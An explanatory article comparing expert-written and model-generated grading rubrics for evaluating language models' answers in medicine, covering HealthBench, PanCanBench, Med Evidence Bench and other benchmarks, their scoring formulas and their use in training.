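# Expert-Written and Model-Generated Grading Criteria in Medicine and Other Professions

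## What grading criteria are and who writes them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer medical, legal and financial questions in free text. Researchers often grade an answer against a list of statements specific to the question, such as that it tells the patient to call an ambulance or that it warns against mixing two drugs. Each statement is a *criterion*, which a grader marks as met or not met. The full list, with the points for each criterion, is a *rubric*. Practising experts write some rubrics, language models generate others, and some are drafted by a model and corrected by an expert. Who writes a rubric matters because the rubric determines what counts as a good answer. AI developers compare models by their scores and train models to score higher. The doctors and lawyers who could write the criteria charge a great deal for their time.

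### Why an answer key is not enough

Until recently, most tests of medical models were collections of multiple-choice questions, as Kaul and Khurshid observe in *Position* (2026). A program can grade these by comparing the model's answers with a key. Patients, however, don't supply a list of possible answers, and they often leave out facts that a doctor would need. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025), Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues reported that a clinical assistant made by their own company, Synduct, scored 95.4% on questions from the United States medical licensing examination and 0.68 out of 1 on a set of difficult open-ended health conversations. The two scores are not on a common scale, but the conversations test things that the examination questions cannot, such as whether the assistant asks for missing information.

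An answer key can also consist of a *reference answer* for each question, meaning a written reply taken as good. But a medical question often has several good replies. For a sore throat, one doctor may advise waiting and list warning signs, while another orders a test first. *MedRealMM* (2026), a set of real Chinese online consultations, rejected matching against a reference answer for this reason. According to *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a study of clinical notes written by AI, correctness also depends on the patient and the situation, and experienced clinicians may differ over what an adequate note of the same visit contains.

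Another option is to ask a grader for one overall mark. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) object that a single mark combines many judgements into a coarse signal and does not show where an answer went wrong. They trace the rubric to educational measurement and describe three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one judgement of the whole answer, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no statements, so the grader decides only whether the answer did each thing, not how well. Most of the rubrics discussed here are atomic.

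### Criteria, points and graders

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) quotes two criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. One reads "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and carries +7 points. The other reads "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" and carries −8 (warfarin is a blood thinner, and too much of it causes bleeding). An answer gains points for meeting a positive criterion, which describes something it should contain, and loses points for meeting a negative one, which describes a fault. The number of points reflects how much the criterion's writer thinks it matters.

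Both of these criteria are *instance-specific*: they belong to one question or case and would make little sense elsewhere. Other criteria, such as a demand for plain language, can serve thousands of questions. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese test of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, and roughly 42% of the criteria appear in only one case. Averaged over 11 models, answers met the recurring criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety compliance 60.2% of the time, but met those on the clinical content of the case only 38.8%. Every model would have scored higher on a rubric made up only of general criteria.

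The *grader* is the person or model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Researchers nearly always use a model because there are tens of thousands of decisions to make. The model typically receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns true or false with a brief reason. Writing criteria and applying them are separate jobs, so physicians may write an entire rubric that only a model applies. Mistakes in either job can cause a wrong score, but a dispute over who should write the criteria concerns only the first job.

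### How points become a score

The usual formula adds up the points of all the criteria that an answer meets, negative ones included, and divides by the total of the positive points alone. In symbols, let $w_j$ be the points of criterion $j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The score of one answer is then

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The following rubric is an invented example. A parent writes that a three-year-old has had a fever of 39 °C since last night and asks what to give her.

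| Criterion (invented) | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs that call for urgent care, such as trouble breathing | +8 | met | met | not met |
| Says that the dose of paracetamol depends on the child's weight | +6 | met | met | not met |
| Asks how much the child is drinking | +4 | not met | met | not met |
| Uses words that a parent will understand | +2 | met | met | met |
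| Recommends aspirin | −9 | not met | met | met |
| **Score** | | 16/20 = 0.80 | 11/20 = 0.55 | −7/20 = −0.35 |

The positive points total 20, so 20 is the denominator for all three answers. Answer B does everything the rubric asks for but also suggests aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in feverish children, so its score falls from 1.00 to 0.55. Answer C scores below zero. The aspirin criterion also illustrates why rubrics are instance-specific, since recommending aspirin might well earn points in a conversation about an adult with a suspected heart attack.

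People could disagree about whether Answer B deserves more than half marks. Zheng and colleagues call this way of scoring compensatory, because good features can make up for a bad one and no minimum applies. Their own measure gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of its 30 criteria, the average that physicians reached when they answered a sample of the cases themselves. The 11 models scored between 39.6% and 52.1% under plain averaging, and between 17.8% and 32.9% when the threshold was applied to the same answers and criteria. The threshold measure is still limited, because all 30 criteria count equally and none subtracts points for dangerous advice.

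A smaller detail, the handling of negative scores, can also change results. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows HealthBench's official procedure, which averages the unchanged scores of all conversations and then raises a negative average to zero. The code outline published by Ravichandran and colleagues raises each negative score to zero before averaging. For three conversations scoring 0.80, 0.55 and −0.35, the first method gives 0.33 and the second 0.45. The second method never gives a lower result than the first, and it raises the result most on hard questions, where negative scores are common. If Synduct computed its 0.68 that way, the score is not strictly comparable with the published scores of other companies' models that the paper lists alongside it.

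Rubric writers must also take care not to count one fault twice. Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce a HealthBench case in which a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder, whose blood pressure keeps falling. One criterion gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, and another takes away 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. Mentioning fluids earns 7 points, and giving a specific dose of clotting factor earns 8. The assistant's answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the clinician to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25. Leaving out the call for help lowered the score by 20 points. Some teams prohibit such double counting. The fourteen clinicians who developed the rubrics for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*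 (2026) let each medical claim count only once per item, and they merged or split overlapping criteria. However, a writer who thinks an omission could kill the patient may want it to count double, and a scale that stops at 10 points leaves few other ways to give it more weight.

### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

HealthBench is the largest set of expert-written criteria, and much of the research on the subject reuses its data. It contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria. Zheng and colleagues report a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Language models produced most of the conversations, which the developers then filtered for quality. Each conversation has one or more messages, and the model being tested writes the next reply. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades that reply.

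The users in these conversations include patients and professionals. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces one conversation in which an emergency physician who sees about 15 cardiac arrests a month asks for a detailed explanation of the latest resuscitation guidelines. The rubric for the reply has ten criteria. The developers sorted the conversations into seven themes: emergency referrals, seeking missing context, global health, health data tasks, fitting language to the user's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and depth of response. They also labelled each criterion with one of five qualities: accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication, and following instructions. Scoring each quality separately can show that a model states correct facts but leaves out essential ones, which a single average would hide.

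About 30% of the criteria in the portion of HealthBench that Agnoli and colleagues used (12,218 of 41,180) are penalties, which describe something the answer should avoid. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 *consensus criteria* recur across conversations and rest on agreement among several physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses them to study how physicians differ as graders. HealthBench also comes with two smaller selections, described in *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests. The Consensus selection has 3,671 conversations to which the consensus criteria apply. The Hard selection has 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time scored below 32%.

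HealthBench Professional, a later test from OpenAI, covers only conversations that medical professionals begin. Kaul and Khurshid count 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. That is about two criteria per conversation, compared with a median of 11 in the original HealthBench, so a single grading decision can change an answer's score substantially. The conversations cover consultation about care, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics, and further rounds of physician review followed. The official score includes an adjustment for length, which *InclusionMed* (2026) also applies, because the length of a response can influence automated grading. A long answer has more chances to mention something that meets a positive criterion.

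OpenAI also had physicians answer the tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and access to the web. The company reported that its model GPT-5.4, working inside its product for clinicians, scored higher than these physicians on its own test. A higher score means that the model's answers met more of what the physicians who wrote the criteria had listed, net of penalties. It doesn't measure whether patients would have fared better. Kaul and Khurshid raise this objection to both tests, because neither uses data on what happened to real patients after treatment.

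### The two uses of criteria

The first use of a rubric is evaluation. Once written, it can be used to grade any number of answers from any source, including systems built later. In September 2026, for example, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google's search engine and graded the AI-written summaries at the top of the results page. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Because the rubrics have separate criteria, the study could also show that the summaries did much better on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%).

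The second use is training by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from numerical scores on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score answers by checking them directly. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics as a way to extend the method to questions where no such check exists.

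The quality of the criteria matters more in training than in evaluation. In an evaluation, a poor criterion distorts the score, and a careful reader may discount it. In training, the model's behaviour changes to satisfy the criterion, and the model has no incentive to do anything the rubric leaves out. A rubric that rewards listing warning signs but doesn't penalise needless alarm may teach a model to alarm people who only have a cold.

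### Three arrangements and the dispute between them

Chen and colleagues sort the ways of producing a rubric by how much people take part, and the same three arrangements organise the debate in medicine, law and finance:

- **Experts write.** Qualified practitioners decide the content of every criterion, as the physicians did for HealthBench. These are *expert-written criteria*.
- **Models write.** A language model produces the list from the question alone, or with the help of a reference answer, a professional guideline, or a comparison of better and worse answers. No expert revises it. These are *model-generated criteria*.
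- **Models draft and experts revise.** For MedRealMM, a model wrote a first rubric from the case and the original doctor's reply. Physicians then pointed out missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked risks, and the cycle repeated until they had nothing more to change. These are *expert-revised criteria*.

Those who favour expert writing hold that a practitioner knows what matters in a particular case, including things that no guideline mentions, and that a profession should set the standard for its own work. Chen and colleagues accept much of this, calling the knowledge that experts contribute "irreplaceable", but consider the cost prohibitive. Advocates of generated criteria doubt that expert writing adds enough to justify the expense. They reason that if a model with good sources lists most of what an expert would list, or if a second expert would have written a different rubric, the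 money might be better spent on covering more questions. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* asks whether clinicians need to write rubrics at all.

Supporters of revision hope to keep the expert's judgement while paying for less of the expert's time. Critics can reply that a person correcting a draft tends to notice errors in it more readily than missing points. Much of this disagreement depends on facts that researchers can measure: how far experts agree with one another, what each kind of rubric leaves out, what it costs, and whether changing who writes the rubric changes how models rank or how a model trained on it behaves.

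## The case for criteria written by experts

### What a practitioner adds

Supporters of expert-written criteria begin with patients whom general advice does not fit. Kaul and Khurshid describe a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and low potassium, who often failed to take her medicines. She was on diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling, and furosemide, which removes fluid but also lowers potassium. Her physician recognised that the furosemide was treating a side effect of the diltiazem, so he or she replaced the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and switched a third drug to a once-daily form to give her fewer tablets to take. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions from guidelines and research, it recommended more furosemide and additional drugs.

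A rubric based on heart-failure guidelines might well have favoured the second plan, because guidelines do not cover side effects that doctors mistake for new illnesses. A physician who has seen this happen can write one criterion that rewards recognising the side effect and another that penalises raising the dose. But Kaul and Khurshid chose the case to illustrate the limits of guidelines, so it doesn't show how often physicians put such knowledge into rubrics.

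Practitioners also know what is possible where they work. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) describes a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench in which a language model drafted changes to the criteria and physicians reviewed them. About 18 of the 67 items flagged in review had problems that came from the model's draft, such as leftover assumptions from foreign health systems or extra requirements. The model detected some contradictions and translation errors, but only the physicians found criteria that were clinically redundant or too specific.

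Another argument is accountability, because a rubric sets a standard of care, if only for a test. Kaul and Khurshid point out that guidelines do not legally bind doctors. Following one may protect a doctor against a malpractice claim, but departing from one is not in itself malpractice. Someone therefore has to judge when a departure is right, and supporters of expert writing want that person to be a licensed practitioner who can defend the decision to colleagues. Rubric writers are still less accountable than doctors in a clinic, since no patient can complain about a badly written criterion.

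An expert is also less likely than a second language model to share the blind spots of the model under test. Kaul and Khurshid demonstrated the risk with a question about a woman whose recurrent pancreatitis cleared up after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They gave Google's Gemini the drug's official label and asked it to check a proposed answer, following a procedure that other researchers had used to build a medical test. Three versions of Gemini approved the wrong answer, that the drug would be ineffective, because labels do not cover unapproved uses. Gemini chose the correct answer when the researchers attached the published case report, so the error came from the document rather than the model's reasoning. A physician who relied on the label alone would have made the same mistake, but a specialist may know of uses that the label leaves out.

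### Two authors and a third to decide

A rubric written by one expert reflects what that expert happened to think of. Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *PanCanBench*, tried to limit this by giving each question to two oncology fellows (doctors training as cancer specialists), who wrote their rubrics separately. The 282 questions came from patients and relatives who had contacted the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, an American charity.

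The fellows could give very different numbers of points to the same criterion. In one published example, both wanted the answer to mention surgery, chemotherapy and radiation, but one fellow gave 10 points to each and the other gave 3, 3 and 2. Part of this gap may reflect a habit of using larger or smaller numbers, since the final score depends on each criterion's share of the total.

The researchers then tested the wording by having two language models grade the same answers with each fellow's rubric. If the scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, a model was told to rewrite the criteria for clarity without adding medical content. One criterion stated that high-dose vitamin C has no proven benefit in cancer. One grader gave an answer no points because it did not say this, while the other gave the same answer all 10 points because it did not support using the vitamin. The rewritten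 criterion requires the answer to say explicitly that the benefit is unproven. The researchers also compared large and small models from the same family, expecting the larger one to score at least as well. This is a weak test, because a larger model can still give worse advice on a particular question.

Next, a model merged criteria that meant the same thing and kept those that only one fellow had written. It recorded who wrote each criterion and how many points they gave it. A third fellow made the final decision on which criteria to keep and how many points each should be worth. The finished rubrics contain 3,130 criteria.

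The instructions to the fellows called for criteria that a pre-medical undergraduate could apply accurately. The fellows therefore make the medical judgements when they write the criteria, and the grader has little left to decide. One question came from a relative of a patient whose cancer seemed to have spread to the liver, although a biopsy had failed to confirm it. The rubric gives 10 points for stating that a biopsy of the suspected site is the best way to confirm the spread, and deducts 5 for stating that scans alone can prove it. A student can check for either statement without knowing whether it is true. Specific criteria help AI graders in the same way. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, found that graders of unequal ability gave more similar results as criteria became more specific.

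The rule still left some room for interpretation. When two fellows graded answers to 40 questions with the finished rubrics, their agreement was only moderate, even though the criteria were supposed to need no expertise. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.518, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Zhao and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to write rubrics, using the same instructions and sample answers they had given the fellows. The 22 models in the study scored 17.9 points higher on average with GPT-5's rubrics than with the fellows', and the best model reached 95.2%. Supporters of expert writing can argue that a model's criteria will match what models already tend to write. The higher scores alone cannot prove this, since GPT-5 may have written easier criteria, and the order of the models hardly changed. The fellows were not wholly independent of the models either,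 because they wrote their rubrics with sample answers from four models, three of which were among the 22 tested.

### Checking each criterion against a source

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* sets out a procedure for catching errors that arise when two authors share an outdated belief. Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals, working in four separate roles, developed the rubrics for the benchmark, called Med Evidence Bench. Nearly half of its 6,411 criteria belong to cases that present a full laboratory report and require the model to diagnose the patient.

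Two medical advisors decided what the tasks should cover and set the principles for writing. Seven specialist annotators wrote the criteria. For a laboratory case, they first marked the abnormal results, then looked for patterns across several tests and for indices a doctor would calculate from the results. They divided the expected answer into the smallest parts a grader could score separately. They assigned points by clinical importance and possible harm, regardless of how much text an answer would need to earn them. Their wording also had to match the strength of the evidence, distinguishing a result that is "suggestive of" a disease from one that is "diagnostic of" it.

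Three evidence verifiers then audited the criteria against a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents. A language-model agent searched the collection and classed each criterion as verified, as lacking sufficient evidence, or as resting on evidence that does not apply to the case, but it could not accept or reject criteria. An author can correctly quote a guideline that does not apply to the patient, so the audit compared the evidence with the case on details such as age, other illnesses, sample type, unit of measurement and the guideline's country of origin. Physicians considered each finding, then revised and resubmitted the rubric until every criterion had evidence that applied to the case.

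Two independent reviewers settled disputes, including those in which current guidelines contradicted one another. Authors are poor judges of their own criteria, and so are people with a stake in the result. The physicians therefore declared any ties to the models under test, to related products and to the organisations that write guidelines. Physicians with a direct conflict took no part in the final decision on the affected criterion, although the published rule does not bar them from writing it. The team fixed the criteria and points on 1 May 2026, before testing the models, so nobody could adjust them to suit the results.

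### Rules for how to investigate

Experts can also judge how someone reaches an answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on audits of hospital records, which the agents had to search themselves. One audit asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent can answer yes or no, or reply that data are missing or the case is medically ambiguous. The benchmark has 25 such scenarios, each applied to 30 patients.

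A panel of clinicians, the Clinical Board, wrote four to nine MUST-DO criteria and three to eight MUST-NOT criteria for each scenario and gave each a weight of 1 or 2. The MUST-NOT criteria prohibit shortcuts, such as drawing a conclusion from an administrative code alone or treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. Someone who has never worked with hospital records might not think of these shortcuts. The criteria are less specific than those for the pancreatic cancer questions because the same ones apply to all 30 patients in a scenario.

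Two clinicians vetted every scenario, confirming that the question resembled real work and revising the thresholds, time windows and exclusions. The team labelled each rule for reaching a verdict by its origin, so that readers can distinguish medical standards from conventions of the test: a named guideline or policy, established clinical knowledge, or a practical choice for the benchmark. If AI graders persistently gave unstable grades on a criterion, the team sent it back to the experts for revision.

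When Chatrath and colleagues stopped crediting correct verdicts that involved a shortcut prohibited by these criteria, the accuracy of the 16 systems fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and their ranking changed. About one in five of the worst-affected system's correct verdicts involved a shortcut. But the clinicians had more say over the rules than over which verdicts counted as correct. Three language models voted on the correct verdict for each of the 750 cases, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three models differed. Clinicians also reviewed a sample of 75 cases, 70 of which had a majority verdict, and agreed with 64 of those verdicts.

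### HealthBench Professional

The studies that analyse HealthBench Professional give little detail about how its physicians worked together. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) describes the criteria as written and vetted by physicians, and Farrow and colleagues refer to large panels of clinicians. Neither description specifies how many physicians reviewed each rubric, whether the writers worked independently, or who decided when they disagreed. Readers therefore cannot tell which weaknesses of a single writer the review could correct.

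Dixit and Hosseini accept that physicians may guarantee the medical correctness of criteria, but doubt that this makes a rubric a good measuring instrument. Some criteria combine several requirements, so an answer can earn full points for a single item if the criterion asks for "at least one of the following", or nothing for leaving out one item if it asks for "all of the following". They split such criteria, divided the points equally among the parts and regraded the same answers. The scores of six models fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one AI grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 under another, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

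Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the split version is not necessarily better, since a physician may have meant that any one of several treatments is enough. A majority of five AI judges also considered 55.9% of the criteria misaligned with the question or too rigid. The judges agreed poorly about which criteria had faults, so physicians need to confirm this figure.

### Can experts justify their criteria and points?

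Critics of expert-written criteria, including the developers of the medical benchmark GAPS, object that experts give no reasons that others can trace. When a physician decides that an answer should mention a certain cause and gives it 5 points, later readers have to take both decisions on trust. The physicians who reviewed the Japanese HealthBench ran into this problem when they questioned the evidence for two criteria. One rewards listing low calcium, magnesium or potassium among the causes of leg cramps, and the other deducts 7 points over the use of cold. The team kept both criteria and added notes.

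Another rubric, for a 50-year-old asking about screening, has conflicting criteria. Two criteria worth 7 points each reward listing tests for other conditions and giving general lifestyle advice, while four others penalise straying from the question. According to *JHealthBench-L*, roughly a third of the flagged items had defects already present in the original criteria.

Criteria are easier to check when they are linked to evidence. In Med Evidence Bench, every criterion that makes a medical claim comes with a record of the supporting document, its version and the exact passage. Anyone who doubts the criterion can look up the passage, and when a guideline changes, the team can find the criteria that depend on it. The team has not yet evaluated this across successive versions of a guideline. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work in electronic health records, extends this record-keeping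 to the review process. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks and grading criteria in several rounds. The developers recorded the text before and after each edit and the reason for it, and physicians then approved or rejected the change.

This answers the objection better for the content of criteria than for their point values. A guideline may support the statement that a drug is dangerous in kidney failure, but it does not specify whether a response that omits this should lose 4 points or 8. In the pancreatic cancer rubric on high-dose vitamin C, recommending a talk with an oncologist earns 10 of the 44 available points, while mentioning possible toxic effects earns 1. The fellows may have had good reasons for this, but the published rubric does not include those reasons. The Clinical Board's scale of 1 and 2 leaves less room for arbitrary choices, but it also means that no error can count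 more than twice as much as another.

A preference for documented evidence can also distort what the criteria reward. In the laboratory cases of Med Evidence Bench, some criteria require the answer to state the relevant rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the question asks only for an interpretation of the case. An answer can be right about the patient and still lose these points. The ten systems earned an average of 16.5% of the points for stating and sourcing the rule, compared with 36.6% of the points for applying evidence to the patient. The developers defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician verify the advice, but they acknowledge that answers based on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit.

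Requiring a source also limits what an expert can contribute. Textbooks list swelling as a side effect of diltiazem, so a criterion about it could pass an evidence audit. It would be harder to find a passage showing that this particular woman needed fewer tablets more than she needed another recommended drug. Med Evidence Bench does not allow medical claims without a source, whereas the labels in CliniCARE-Bench allow a rule to rest on established clinical knowledge if its origin is clear.

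Experts may not use that freedom much. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of HealthBench Professional's criteria on clinical facts or decisions have direct support in a guideline or similar document. This weakens the complaint that expert criteria lack a basis, since someone could add most of the references afterwards, but it also weakens the claim that experts supply what the documents leave out. Large studies suggest that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time in practice, and Kaul and Khurshid suspect that physicians rely more on documents when the task is abstract. The two percentages measure different things, and some doctors depart from guidelines because their training is out of date. But if the physicians who write a rubric mostly restate the guidelines, a model with access to the same documents might be able to write much of it at lower cost.

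## The case for criteria written by models

The main argument for generated criteria is that physicians may write good rubrics but cannot write enough of them. A developer who trains a model with rubrics needs one for every question the model practises on. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 155,000 criteria for 20,166 medical questions, more than three times as many criteria as HealthBench's physicians wrote. *RubricHub* (2026) covers about 110,000 questions from several fields. Without generated criteria, a developer would have to leave out most of these questions or grade the answers with general criteria, which ignore the details of the case.

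Generated criteria are also easier to renew, which matters because medical guidance changes and questions from published tests end up in the training data of new models. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases from online medical communities every week and generates the criteria automatically, a pace that a panel of physicians would struggle to match. Of the 38 models tested, 84% scored lower on cases that appeared after their training data ended than on earlier ones. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to memorised test cases and outdated knowledge, although the newer cases may also have been harder.

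Another argument for model-written criteria is that they are more consistent. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *GAPS* that HealthBench's points come without stated reasons, so two questions may follow different standards, and nobody can tell how the points relate to the strength of the medical evidence. A generator follows the same instructions for every question and can record a source for each criterion. But a flaw in those instructions affects every rubric it produces, whereas the mistakes of many physicians partly cancel out over thousands of questions.

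These advantages are worth little if the criteria are poor, and their quality depends largely on the material the model receives.

### The question alone

In the simplest method, a language model receives the question and instructions, then returns a list of criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues describe several versions in their survey. Some extract a plain checklist from the user's request, while a system called Qworld repeatedly divides the question until each part is a yes-or-no criterion. In every version, the criteria can contain only what the question states and what the model learned in training, so they will miss guidance that appeared later. If the model under test has learned the same misconception as the model that wrote the criteria, the rubric may reward that misconception.

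Results depend heavily on which model writes the rubric. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, compared generated rubrics with the physicians' rubrics for 254 HealthBench conversations. They used gpt-oss-120b to split the physicians' criteria into single requirements and GPT-4.1 to decide whether the generated rubric implied each one. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote in one step covered 40.84% of the requirements. Those from Llama-3.3-70B covered 6.28%, hardly more than a fixed list of six general criteria (4.22%).

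A better model cannot solve every problem with generated criteria, because some questions contain too little information. If a patient asks whether her tablets are safe without naming them, a model writing the criteria has to guess which risks matter. *QUBRIC* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about open-ended questions in general and proposes improving the question and the rubric together.

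### A reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues gave the generator a reference answer as well as the question. They used GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, for science. The instructions call for 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title, a one-sentence description, a number of points and one of four labels:

- **Essential** (5 points): a critical fact or safety check, without which the answer is invalid.
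- **Important** (3 or 4 points): key reasoning, completeness or clarity.
- **Optional** (1 or 2 points): helpful style or additional depth.
- **Pitfall** (−1 or −2 points): a mistake or omission that is common for this particular question.

Each criterion must contain all the information a grader without medical training would need to apply it. For one way of scoring answers in training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points with fixed weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They phrased the pitfalls as mistakes to avoid, so an answer earned credit for avoiding them.

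In one of their examples, a 65 kg man has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and the task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the excess acid) of 40 by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. GPT-4o turned this answer into seven criteria. Using the formula earns 5 points, recommending about 150 mEq earns another 5, and explaining why the first dose is only partial earns 4.

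The reference answer attributes the 150 mEq to clinical guidelines but names none. If the figure is wrong, an answer with a better dose loses 5 of the 22 available points, and a model trained on the rubric learns the wrong dose. The question also looks faulty. It gives a blood pH of 7.05 and a bicarbonate level of 5, which by the usual formula imply a base deficit of about 23, not 40. The rubric would give an answer that arrived at 780 full marks for the calculation, and it offers no points for noting the discrepancy.

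A reference answer can also be incomplete. The instructions warn the generator of this and tell it to use the answer only as guidance, so it may add unchecked points from its own knowledge. The reference answer also doesn't always come from a practitioner, since Gunjal and colleagues say that experts or stronger language models may have written it.

Gunjal and colleagues concede that the pitfalls are a weak part of the method. Writing a good one requires anticipating how other models will go wrong, which often takes human intuition and professional knowledge. Only 13% of the medical criteria are pitfalls, whereas penalties make up a much larger share of HealthBench's criteria. Reference answers did make the rubrics more useful overall. AI graders identified the preferable answer of a pair more accurately with rubrics based on a reference answer than with rubrics based on the question alone.

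### A physician's advice

Yan and colleagues used advice that verified physicians had posted in four online communities, two in English and two in Chinese. Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, first divided each discussion into the patient's account, the question and the separate pieces of advice. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then searched guidelines and medical literature and marked each piece of advice as supported, neutral or contradicted. The team discarded any case with contradicted advice. Qwen3-4B also checked that every detail came from the original discussion.

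The same small model then wrote the criteria in three steps. First, it assigned the case a theme and kept only the advice that fitted the theme, so for an emergency it would drop a recommendation about long-term diet. Next, it turned each remaining fact into something to reward or penalise. One published criterion rewards naming norovirus as the likely cause, and another penalises suggesting antibiotics for a viral infection. Finally, it labelled each criterion with a quality such as accuracy or safety and gave it between −10 and 10 points. This produced 16,702 criteria for 2,756 cases, about six per case.

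The search for contradictions can catch a physician's mistakes, a safeguard that the reference answers in *Rubrics as Rewards* lacked. But it cannot distinguish a mistake from a justified exception. In the case that Kaul and Khurshid describe, the physician who reduced the 87-year-old's furosemide departed from what a heart-failure guideline would suggest. If she had posted her advice online, the system might have discarded the case as contradicting the evidence. The rubrics would then contain little of the individual judgement that supporters of expert writing value in physicians.

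Omissions from the criteria are harder to detect than errors. A physician replying online may write only a few lines, and an answer earns no credit for good advice that she left out. This may help explain why the best model, GPT-5.2, scored only 39.2%. Yan and colleagues had two physicians judge whether each of 292 sampled criteria was accurate and relevant, which can reveal wrong criteria but not missing ones.

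### A guideline and the studies behind it

Chen, Sun and colleagues started from a guideline instead of an answer. They used the non-small-cell lung cancer guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres. They added three levels of citations, starting with the works the guideline cites, then froze the collection. Software converted the guideline into an outline of its sections and a map linking conditions to treatments. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote patient cases for the harder questions. An AI agent then wrote the rubrics, but the researchers don't name the model behind it.

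The agent imitates a committee that writes guidelines. It first restates the question in PICO format (population, intervention, comparator and outcome). One question concerns a 55-year-old man whose scan shows a 1 cm lung nodule with a small solid part. The restated question might be how surgery (intervention) affects survival (outcome) in adults with such nodules (population), compared with a second scan some months later (comparator).

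The agent then searches the frozen collection in a fixed order: guidelines, systematic reviews, randomised trials and observational studies. The order comes from GRADE, a system that guideline committees use to rate the certainty of evidence for a recommendation. If the agent finds too little, it relaxes the PICO question step by step, for example by accepting studies of a broader group of patients, but it keeps any detail that matters for safety. It then drafts an answer with notes on the certainty of the evidence and extracts the criteria from the draft, recording a citation for each.

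The positive criteria are classed as must-have, should-have or nice-to-have. The negative ones range from near misses, which leave the recommendation unchanged, through inferior treatments to critical errors, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take. A single critical error reduces the score to zero, regardless of the other criteria. The published set has 1,691 criteria for 92 questions, with about 12 positive and 7 negative per question.

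This procedure answers only part of the objection to expert weighting, because GRADE rates how certain a claim is, not how much it matters that an answer includes it. The agent still has to judge whether a fact is a must-have or a nice-to-have. Chen, Sun and colleagues report no test of these judgements, and they consider human checking of the rubrics essential. Their automated graders agreed with five senior clinicians 90% of the time on whether answers met the criteria, but this result doesn't show whether the criteria were right.

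The criteria also go out of date when the guideline does. The collection contains works that the guideline cites but not later works that cite the guideline. If a trial overturns a recommendation a month after the guideline is published, the rubric continues to reward the old treatment, with a citation that makes the criterion look reliable. The team can correct this by rerunning the procedure on the next edition, which is faster than reconvening a panel, but it must wait for NCCN to revise the guideline.

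Cases that no guideline covers are a harder problem. Chen, Sun and colleagues included just 7 questions, out of 92, for which the evidence supports only part of the decision, such as how to manage a lung nodule in the second trimester of pregnancy. They discarded cases without adequate evidence, so the test leaves out the situations in which clinicians must rely most on experience.

### Evidence found for each question

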